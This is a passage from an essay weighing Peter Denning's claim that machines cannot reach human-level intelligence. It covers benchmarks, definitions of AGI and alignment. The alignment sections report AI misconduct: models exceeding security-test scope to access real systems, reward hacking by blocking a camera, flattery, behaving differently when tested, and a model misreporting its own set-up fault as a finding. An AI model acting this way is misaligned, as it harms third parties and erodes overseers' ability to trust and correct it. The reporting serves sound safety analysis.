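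The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no biological body and could not experience anything, so they had to change the questions about the senses and movement to ask how much *human beings* experience each thing. The task therefore tested what the models knew about human experience, and even perfect answers would not have shown that a model had any experience of its own.

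Xu and colleagues then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no good evidence that the model did worse.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four models succeeded in 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All the successes for the senses and movement were GPT-4's. On vision, touch, and movements of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with one another. This may only mean that it gave average answers, while each person's ratings differed from the average in their own way.

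A second analysis considered several features together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people consider pasta much more similar to noodles than to roses. The models' judgements of similarity were again closest to people's on general features. Agreement was lower on the senses and much lower on movement for the two ChatGPT models, and about equally low on both for Google's models.

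Xu and colleagues suggest that the weakness on movement may arise because people rarely describe movements in writing, or because concepts of movement depend more on bodily experience. The second explanation would support Denning, but the first would mean only that data is lacking, which recordings of movement might provide.

Training on images appeared to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people's ratings linked closely with vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of this link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

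However, the models differed in more than their use of images. GPT-4 also went from far below human agreement to about level with it on taste. In people's ratings, taste has almost no link with vision, so images are unlikely to explain that gain. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) used the same sensory ratings and found that models trained on images did no better on vision than the others. All the models in that study matched people less well on the senses than on general features.

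These results support a limited version of Denning's claim, that models trained mostly on text capture the bodily aspects of a word's meaning less well than its other aspects. But GPT-4's results show that the gap can narrow without a body, and the main models in Xu and colleagues' study date from 2023.

### Does AGI have to feel anything?

Most definitions of AGI do not mention feeling. IBM's definition refers to cognitive abilities across tasks, and *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* describes AGI as AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence. Denning's phrase "human-level intelligence" does not mention feeling either, but he counts feelings among the domains of tacit knowledge that human intelligence depends on.

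The best reason for including feeling is that moods and emotions may help people notice what matters. If they do, a machine without them would be less capable. It might miss that a colleague was close to tears, or have no basis for deciding which of two goals was more important. Denning would have to show that only feeling can do this, and neither he nor Rousse offers evidence for that. A reward signal can make some outcomes count for more than others in a machine's training, and Sony's table tennis robot beat professionals apparently without needing moods.

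The argument against requiring feelings for understanding is that a system may have ability without experience, or experience without ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program might understand without being conscious. A robot might also be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) does not use the word "understanding", to avoid verbal disputes.

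Tests can show what a machine can do, but no agreed test shows whether it feels anything. Harnad is as confident that language models do not feel as he is that people do, but he says this confidence comes from empathy, which is itself a feeling, rather than from a philosophical argument.

If AGI has to feel, Denning may be right that computers will never reach it. But a computer could then do every job as well as a person without being AGI. If AGI doesn't have to feel, the system in Searle's room might count as AGI, provided it could do everything else people can.

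### Would a robot body be enough?

Some roboticists also think language without a body is not enough for intelligence. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) compares language models to sophisticated "calculators" for words and rejects Turing's idea that conversation alone can test intelligence. This objection does not obviously require the body to be alive.

Denning thinks a biological body is necessary, but he gives little reason why. He and Rousse accept that machines can have hardware bodies, which they value for their strength and speed. They argue that people's skill is inseparable from their bodies, but this leaves open whether a body made of other materials could support the same skill.

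Rousse offers a better reason, that caring is "likely grounded" in the fact that we are fragile, mortal and dependent on one another. Engineers could reproduce some of this, since a robot's battery can run down, its parts can wear out, and it may need others to repair it. But if its owners could restore it from a backup, it would not be mortal in the way people are. Nobody knows whether a more vulnerable robot would care about anything or only act as if it did.

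Others appeal to biology more directly. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with the chatbot LaMDA. The Stanford philosopher John Etchemendy then said, according to Communications of the ACM, that LaMDA was not sentient because it lacked the physiology for sensations and feelings. Animals are the only things we know have feelings, so it is reasonable to doubt that LaMDA has them, but this doesn't prove that nothing else could. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through specific biological powers, which nobody has identified, but he allowed that an artificial system with equivalent powers could think.

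A biological body might not be enough for Denning, since he and Lewis argued in 2019 that general intelligence also depends on a community. The publisher's description of his new book, on the bookselling site Schweitzer Online, lists care, understanding and respect as powers "that no machine can have". A robot with living nerves and muscles that grew up among people would be a difficult case for that claim, because it would be a machine with both the body and the community Denning requires.

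## How far have machines come in expert and creative work?

Long before *Turing's Mistake*, Denning predicted what machines would be able to do, and several of his predictions are specific enough to compare with what AI had achieved by late 2026.

### What Denning expected

In the 1990 column, Denning had "no doubt" that within fifty years many machines would do tasks that people then associated with thinking, and that people would still regard them as only machines. He expected ideas about thinking to shift to keep people and machines apart, as he believed they had before. For two centuries after Newton, people saw logical deduction as the height of thought, but it came to seem too mechanical, and by 1990 many saw thinking as the creation of new ideas.

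Machines already do many expert and creative tasks, well ahead of the 2040 deadline. People disagree about whether they are still only machines. But if people redefine thinking whenever a machine seems to do it, their refusal to call a machine intelligent is poor evidence that it isn't.

In their 2019 American Scientist article, Denning and Lewis ranked machines by what they could learn, which let them avoid defining intelligence. Machines at a lower level cannot learn some functions that machines at a higher level can.

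| Level | Kind of machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | A thermostat |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| 2 | Supervised learning | A neural network trained on labelled photographs |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Many programs that share notes until they agree on a solution |
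| 5 | Creative AI | None in 2019 |
| 6 | Aspirational AI, such as conscious or compassionate machines | None in 2019 |

In *Hierarchy of Learning* (Perkins, Denning and Lewis, 2020), an exchange the magazine later printed, a reader named Perkins objected that the top two levels of the ranking describe goals, whereas the others describe methods. A program that learns without supervision might learn enough to become creative, and so reach level 5 without any new method. The ranking's two authors, Denning and Lewis, replied that levels 5 and 6 were "a little different" because no such machine existed and nobody knew whether one could. Their reply gives no reason to think that the methods at levels 2 to 4 must stop short of creativity.

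The 2019 article suggests a test for level 5, which is whether a machine can be creative without a team. Denning and Lewis doubted that one could, because they thought creativity depended on many people's assessments of new possibilities.

In 2022, Denning and Arquilla concluded that neural networks were "unlikely to perform at the level of human experts". They accepted that machines could reveal possibilities people had missed, as when AlphaGo won with a move that human players had considered absurd. But they attributed such discoveries to "superior searching" rather than creativity.

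### An eighty-year-old question about dots

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have since solved several important open problems in mathematics. One concerns a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n dots on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A row of n dots one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because most dots have four neighbours and each pair involves two dots. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring dots are 1/5 of a unit apart, a dot five steps along the row is one unit away, and so is a dot three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most dots in a large grid then have 12 others one unit away, which gives nearly 6n pairs.

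Other spacings produce more of these coincidences. As the grid grows, the number of pairs per dot can increase without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The unit distance conjecture was that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ greater than 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n. Testing arrangements one at a time could not prove this, so the model needed a general argument. The result was new, and most mathematicians had expected the opposite. If this was "superior searching", the model was searching among ideas, which is hard to distinguish from what mathematicians do.

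But Erdős had posed the question, and it was already clear what would count as an answer. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September, OpenAI's agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that in 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees hardly any sign that today's systems can pose important questions or open new areas of mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has been better at finding counterexamples than at developing theories, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

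People also still have to judge the results. After OpenAI announced advances on ten old math problems, mathematicians had to confirm that the computer-checked statements matched the original questions and assess how much the findings mattered, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*.

In an earlier case from physics, four physicists, one of whom worked at OpenAI, were stuck on a problem until ChatGPT-5.2 Pro guessed the answer, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model then proved it in 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Denning and Arquilla had recommended this kind of partnership, but they expected the machine to contribute speed and the people expertise.

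These results meet part of the test for level 5. Machines have produced ideas that experts lacked, but on questions that people chose.

### Fifty calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* tested more routine expertise. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialities considerably longer.

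One problem is to find the Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes, in a four-dimensional model. An existing paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, but the question is terse and doesn't mention the paper or the steps needed. The solver has to identify the relevant paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically without making errors at the points where they break down.

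Each AI agent tried all the problems once with web access and once without. No human gave it hints.

| Model | Correct with web access | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had got several more problems wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions. As recently as February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models could solve few research-level problems.

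Denning and Arquilla's forecast was therefore wrong about this kind of work. The weaker models made the sort of mistake they had in mind, such as using the five-dimensional formulas in four dimensions, but the best model did not. However, the test favoured machines by requiring answers that a computer could check. In *PHYRD* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues also marked the parts of each problem. Without tools, the five models they tested solved between 19% and 74% of problems that changed the conditions of a published result. With tools, four of them solved more, but still made conceptual errors and left out arguments.

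Chandra and colleagues call their own problems "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. A physicist also has to construct theories, ask the right questions about them and turn those questions into calculations. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, agents are poor at this, and when asked to suggest new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The team could not quantify these impressions, but choosing problems well takes the kind of judgement Denning means by tacit knowledge.

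### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists call this judgement "taste". They usually develop it by working alongside other scientists and find it hard to reduce to rules. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight AI research tasks to measure one part of it, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results.

The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, writes the program, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the same tasks, with at least two on each, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

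The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

for the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven tasks it agreed to do. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

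Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model, with access to the web, classify 540 of the models' official entries by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published components, and a few changed a component. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' entries, of which 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined components and 8% changed one. The lack of invention therefore does not distinguish the models from the experts, and it may have more to do with what people can invent in 40 hours of computing.

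The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This is a weakness in judgement, but not a good example of tacit knowledge, because the experts' method fits in one sentence of a prompt.

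A more serious limitation is that the tasks had a clear score, which research problems seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. Jaffe and Sherburn also did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving, the skill in which Chandra and colleagues found agents weakest.

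### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so their scores do not mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

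In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in the set-up. In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer's was clean and simple.

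The chart is good evidence for Denning's argument. People pick up house style largely from examples, but the model had examples and did not pick it up. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgement or learning from examples.

By November there were newer models, but Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six tested met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work might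 not have helped. However, two Claude models met the standard for an outside contractor when analysing a data centre.

These failures are evidence against the idea that a machine able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can do anything a researcher can, but they do not show that the missing judgement is impossible to encode. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. An employee also has months to learn what colleagues consider important, whereas a model has only its instructions and files. Patel, who expects rapid progress, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result.

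### Has AGI arrived?

Some researchers think these systems already have general intelligence, despite their failures. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a group of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, wrote that the evidence was clear. They judge machines by the standard people apply to one another, which doesn't require being good at everything or making revolutionary discoveries.

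They consider three levels of evidence, according to a University of California article by Johnson. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal in an academic olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading language models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third.

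Salvaggio replied that the argument is circular, because engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. A model that passes a bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but may not care whether what it says is true. This objection is fair when the evidence is conversation, but much weaker when it is a proof or a working program. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

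Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, quoted in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), objected instead that general intelligence originally meant coping reliably with new situations, which success on benchmarks does not show. They dismissed the early AI solutions to Erdős's problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems were open only because few people had tried them. That explanation does not fit the unit distance conjecture or Navier–Stokes, which were both famous. Epoch's tests give more support to their point about reliability.

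Another critic, in *Turing cycles* (2026), complained that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The second term has many definitions, and Kahn (2026) compares several in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Whether machines have achieved AGI depends heavily on the definition used.

| What AGI requires | Who uses the definition | Has AI met it? |
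|---|---|---|
| Enough breadth and depth of ability | Chen and colleagues | Yes, in their view |
| Building a technology company worth $1 billion | The podcaster Lex Fridman, in a question to Huang | Yes, according to Huang |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Epoch's tests suggest not |
| The potential to earn $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft | OpenAI was nowhere near it in March 2026 |
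| At least median adult performance in all ten cognitive faculties | Google DeepMind researchers | Not in March 2026 |
| The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Human-level intelligence, including knowing what words mean | Denning | No, in his view |

Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, conceded that the billion-dollar company might not last and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

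Chen and colleagues could agree with the DeepMind researchers about every test result and still disagree about whether a machine counts as AGI, because the DeepMind definition does not let strength in one faculty make up for weakness in another. In March, Kahn reported that models trailed average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

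The choice of definition can also matter legally. OpenAI's revised agreement with Microsoft requires an expert panel to verify any claim by the company that it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

No score in mathematics or physics would settle Denning's disagreement with Chen and colleagues, because he also requires the machine to understand.

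### When might machines match the best experts?

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that machines are good at, because developers can test whether a new method works and do not need a deep theory of why. For example, he says researchers might have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

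*TasteVal* offers some support for this, since most of the experts also combined known components. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as in their small tasks.

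Forecasters disagree mostly about what happens once AI does much of the research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than a 50% chance that a rapid feedback loop would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 20%. Erdil doubts that better software can keep accelerating progress for long without more computing power and real-world data. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, as Patel reports in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

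Erdil's view is the most useful comparison with Denning's because he doubts there will be a sudden leap but is confident in steady progress. He expects robots to do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. His median date for full automation is 2040, the target year of Denning's fifty-year prediction.

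## Would machines that miss unspoken context be impossible to align?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend, but people put only a small part of what they intend into words. A manager who asks an AI agent to cut travel costs will not think to add that it mustn't cancel the flight home of someone already abroad. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning thinks machines cannot read such unspoken context, so reliably aligning them may be impossible. He also thinks people cannot read the tacit knowledge that neural networks form, which would make a misunderstanding hard to find before it did damage. He writes, "We do not yet know how to live safely with these machines."

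This argument combines three claims: that machines do not grasp what people mean, that they will therefore not do what people mean, and that people cannot check whether they do. These claims do not have to be true or false together. A con artist understands what a victim wants but does not provide it, and a system could be well aligned even if nobody could confirm it.

### Do models grasp what people mean?

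Developers convey unstated standards to language models mainly by training them on human preferences. A person compares two replies and picks the better one, without having to say why. The second network that learns to predict these choices, called the reward model, gives each reply a score r. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards. The people comparing replies play the same role as the inspector whose verdicts trained the perceptron.

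In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices were enough, and they took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

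The method fails when people cannot see what they are rewarding. Another simulated robot in the same project was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to do so. Language models can similarly win approval by flattering people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to agree with users, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

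People also cannot pass on standards they don't have. In *Three AI Futures*, the 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Denning objects that companies hire low-paid workers with little knowledge of a field to label its data. For example, such workers identified polyps in colon images to train a cancer-screening system. This is a good objection to how some companies collect data, but they could hire specialists instead.

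Tests suggest that models have learned a good deal about everyday norms. In 2025 Pontus Strimling and colleagues asked several models to judge how appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average human judgement than any human participant did. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 98.7% of people and GPT-5 outperformed 97.8%. Comparing individuals with an average favoured the models, as it did with GPT-4's word ratings. The models also tended to make the same errors as each other.

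Denning and Arquilla wrote in 2022 that social norms and a sense of relevance come from a "background of obviousness", and that it was hard to see how a machine could master it. Strimling's results are hard to reconcile with this, at least for norms that many people share. But whoever writes a scenario has already picked out the facts that matter. The agent cutting travel costs would have to find out for itself that one of the bookings belonged to somebody stranded overseas, and it might never check.

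### Do they act on what they grasp?

A system that knows what people want may still do something else. The research nonprofit METR (2026) evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In a June progress report, it grades incidents partly by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond the limits its user intended. An agent can do that only if it has some grasp of those limits, so these incidents differ from the failure Denning describes.

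Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Because their context was false, the incidents look like the problem Denning has in mind. Anthropic at first took a similar view. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says the company told Congress that the incidents resulted from the misconfiguration and were not evidence of "misaligned goals", then later backed away from that claim.

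In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the testers had provided internet access on purpose, a wrong belief about the connection cannot explain what happened. They had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the proportion does not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

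Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, arguing themselves into convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault is a failure to understand what people would want.

Denning's argument fits these cases better when applied to a model's reward rather than its knowledge. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for completing a task, and the reward may leave out limits that everyone took for granted. A model might know those limits from the text it learned from and still learn to ignore them, because nothing in its training penalised it for doing so. That would be a serious problem for alignment, but developers can change a reward once they notice what it omits.

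Even people who worry a great deal about alignment don't think present models usually ignore human intentions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would, though he considers it a close call. He is still very worried about future models.

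### Can people read the machine?

In their 2022 column, Denning and Arquilla said it appeared impossible to tell which connections in a neural network matter for a given behaviour. Researchers in a field called interpretability have since made some progress on this.

One difficulty is that a single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train another network to rewrite the pattern of activity, x, as a sum of simpler patterns called features:

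x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each f is its strength. There may be millions of features, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero at any one moment, so people can try to work out what the few active features stand for. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its strength, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour and did not merely accompany it.

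Anthropic's 2025 work on arithmetic bears more directly on tacit knowledge. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another determined that it must end in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model's answer described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had a skill that it could not correctly describe, much as people do in Polanyi's account, and the researchers could partly read that skill. Like the edits to GPT-J's stored facts, this counts against Denning's statement that "we cannot read theirs". However, Anthropic said that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that analysing a few dozen words could take hours.

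Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their models' raw reasoning. Written reasoning is far easier to read than a list of features, but it may be unreliable, since a model's account of its own method can be wrong, as in the arithmetic example.

Nobody can read everything that models write, either. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search missed some records, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. It found nothing else as serious, but that result depends partly on Claude having judged the records correctly.

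### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues that its models are safe enough despite these gaps. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument relies heavily on people's ability to detect misalignment.

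In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models covered, which went up to July, was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

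The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Outsiders have had less evidence in other cases. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

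AI systems are hard to check partly because models read context too well. Denning and Arquilla recommended testing AI systems thoroughly in the conditions in which people will use them, but that works only if a system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. METR (2026), commenting on an earlier Anthropic report, was concerned that models may notice when they are being tested, and Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations. A model that picks up on unstated signs of a test is doing something Denning says machines cannot do, yet this ability makes his conclusion about alignment more plausible.

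Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. The evidence therefore supports Denning's claim that nobody can yet show that these systems are reliably aligned, but it gives much less support to his explanation, that machines cannot read what people leave unsaid.

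### The automation singularity

Denning considers networks of less intelligent agents a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The blurb for his book describes a world in which "not-very-intelligent machines force conformity to their goals".

*Three AI Futures* explains how this might happen. Denning considers three forecasts: that people will merge with superintelligent machines, that automation will create a utopia, and that autonomous agents will provide a vast range of services. He thinks the first two are unlikely, but he takes the utopian forecast's account of automation seriously. That account comes from S. M. Sohn's book *The Last AI of Humanity*, which describes four levels of automation leading to abundance at almost no cost, without requiring AGI. Denning thinks the same path could lead to "human subjugation by uncaring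 machines", which he calls an automation singularity.

| Sohn's level | What AI takes over | What Denning fears or already sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts of a person's job, as an assistant | Advice that is intrusive, wrong or untrustworthy |
| 2 | Whole business roles, as an agent | Software that refuses service to anyone who does not follow its rules, and constant surveillance of workers |
| 3 | Companies | Customer service that allows no exceptions and leads to nobody with the power to help; too few specialists left to repair systems after an attack |
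| 4 | Government | Misinformation that destroys trust; AIs that set their own goals, try to control groups of people and cut off those who do not comply |

Many readers will recognise the second and third levels. Denning observes that automating an office's forms often moves the work to the people who fill them in, so the office looks more productive while everyone else becomes less productive. But people wrote the rules these systems follow, and companies choose not to pay for staff who could make exceptions. Machines have goals of their own only at the fourth level, and Denning asserts this step without explaining how it would happen.

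### Does the danger depend on tacit knowledge?

Automation has already done serious harm without any intelligence. From 2015 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they appeared to have concealed that much each fortnight while on benefits. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

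Robodebt did miss context, but the facts it missed were on people's payslips, so they weren't tacit. Better understanding wouldn't necessarily have protected anyone, since a machine that could recognise sarcasm about the government would be more useful to an institution that wants to control people. Denning's warning about automation could therefore be right even if his argument about tacit knowledge is wrong.

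Deploying many agents adds another risk. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each do 100 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 goes badly beyond what anyone intended, that is ten incidents a day. Agents can also work together in ways nobody planned. Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks, at times posing as its administrator (*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, 2026). Moody objects to the word "rogue" as anthropomorphic. The case supports Denning's view that agents can cause trouble without being close to superintelligent.

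### The case for fearing superintelligence more

People who consider superintelligence the larger danger see the same incidents as early signs of it. Joe Benton, a former member of Anthropic's safety team, expects that AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that people may be unable to constrain such systems, whose drives may differ from their overseers', and that "humanity may not survive this transition".

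METR's reason for calling the present risk low gives this view some support, because safety that depends mainly on what models cannot yet do will weaken as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

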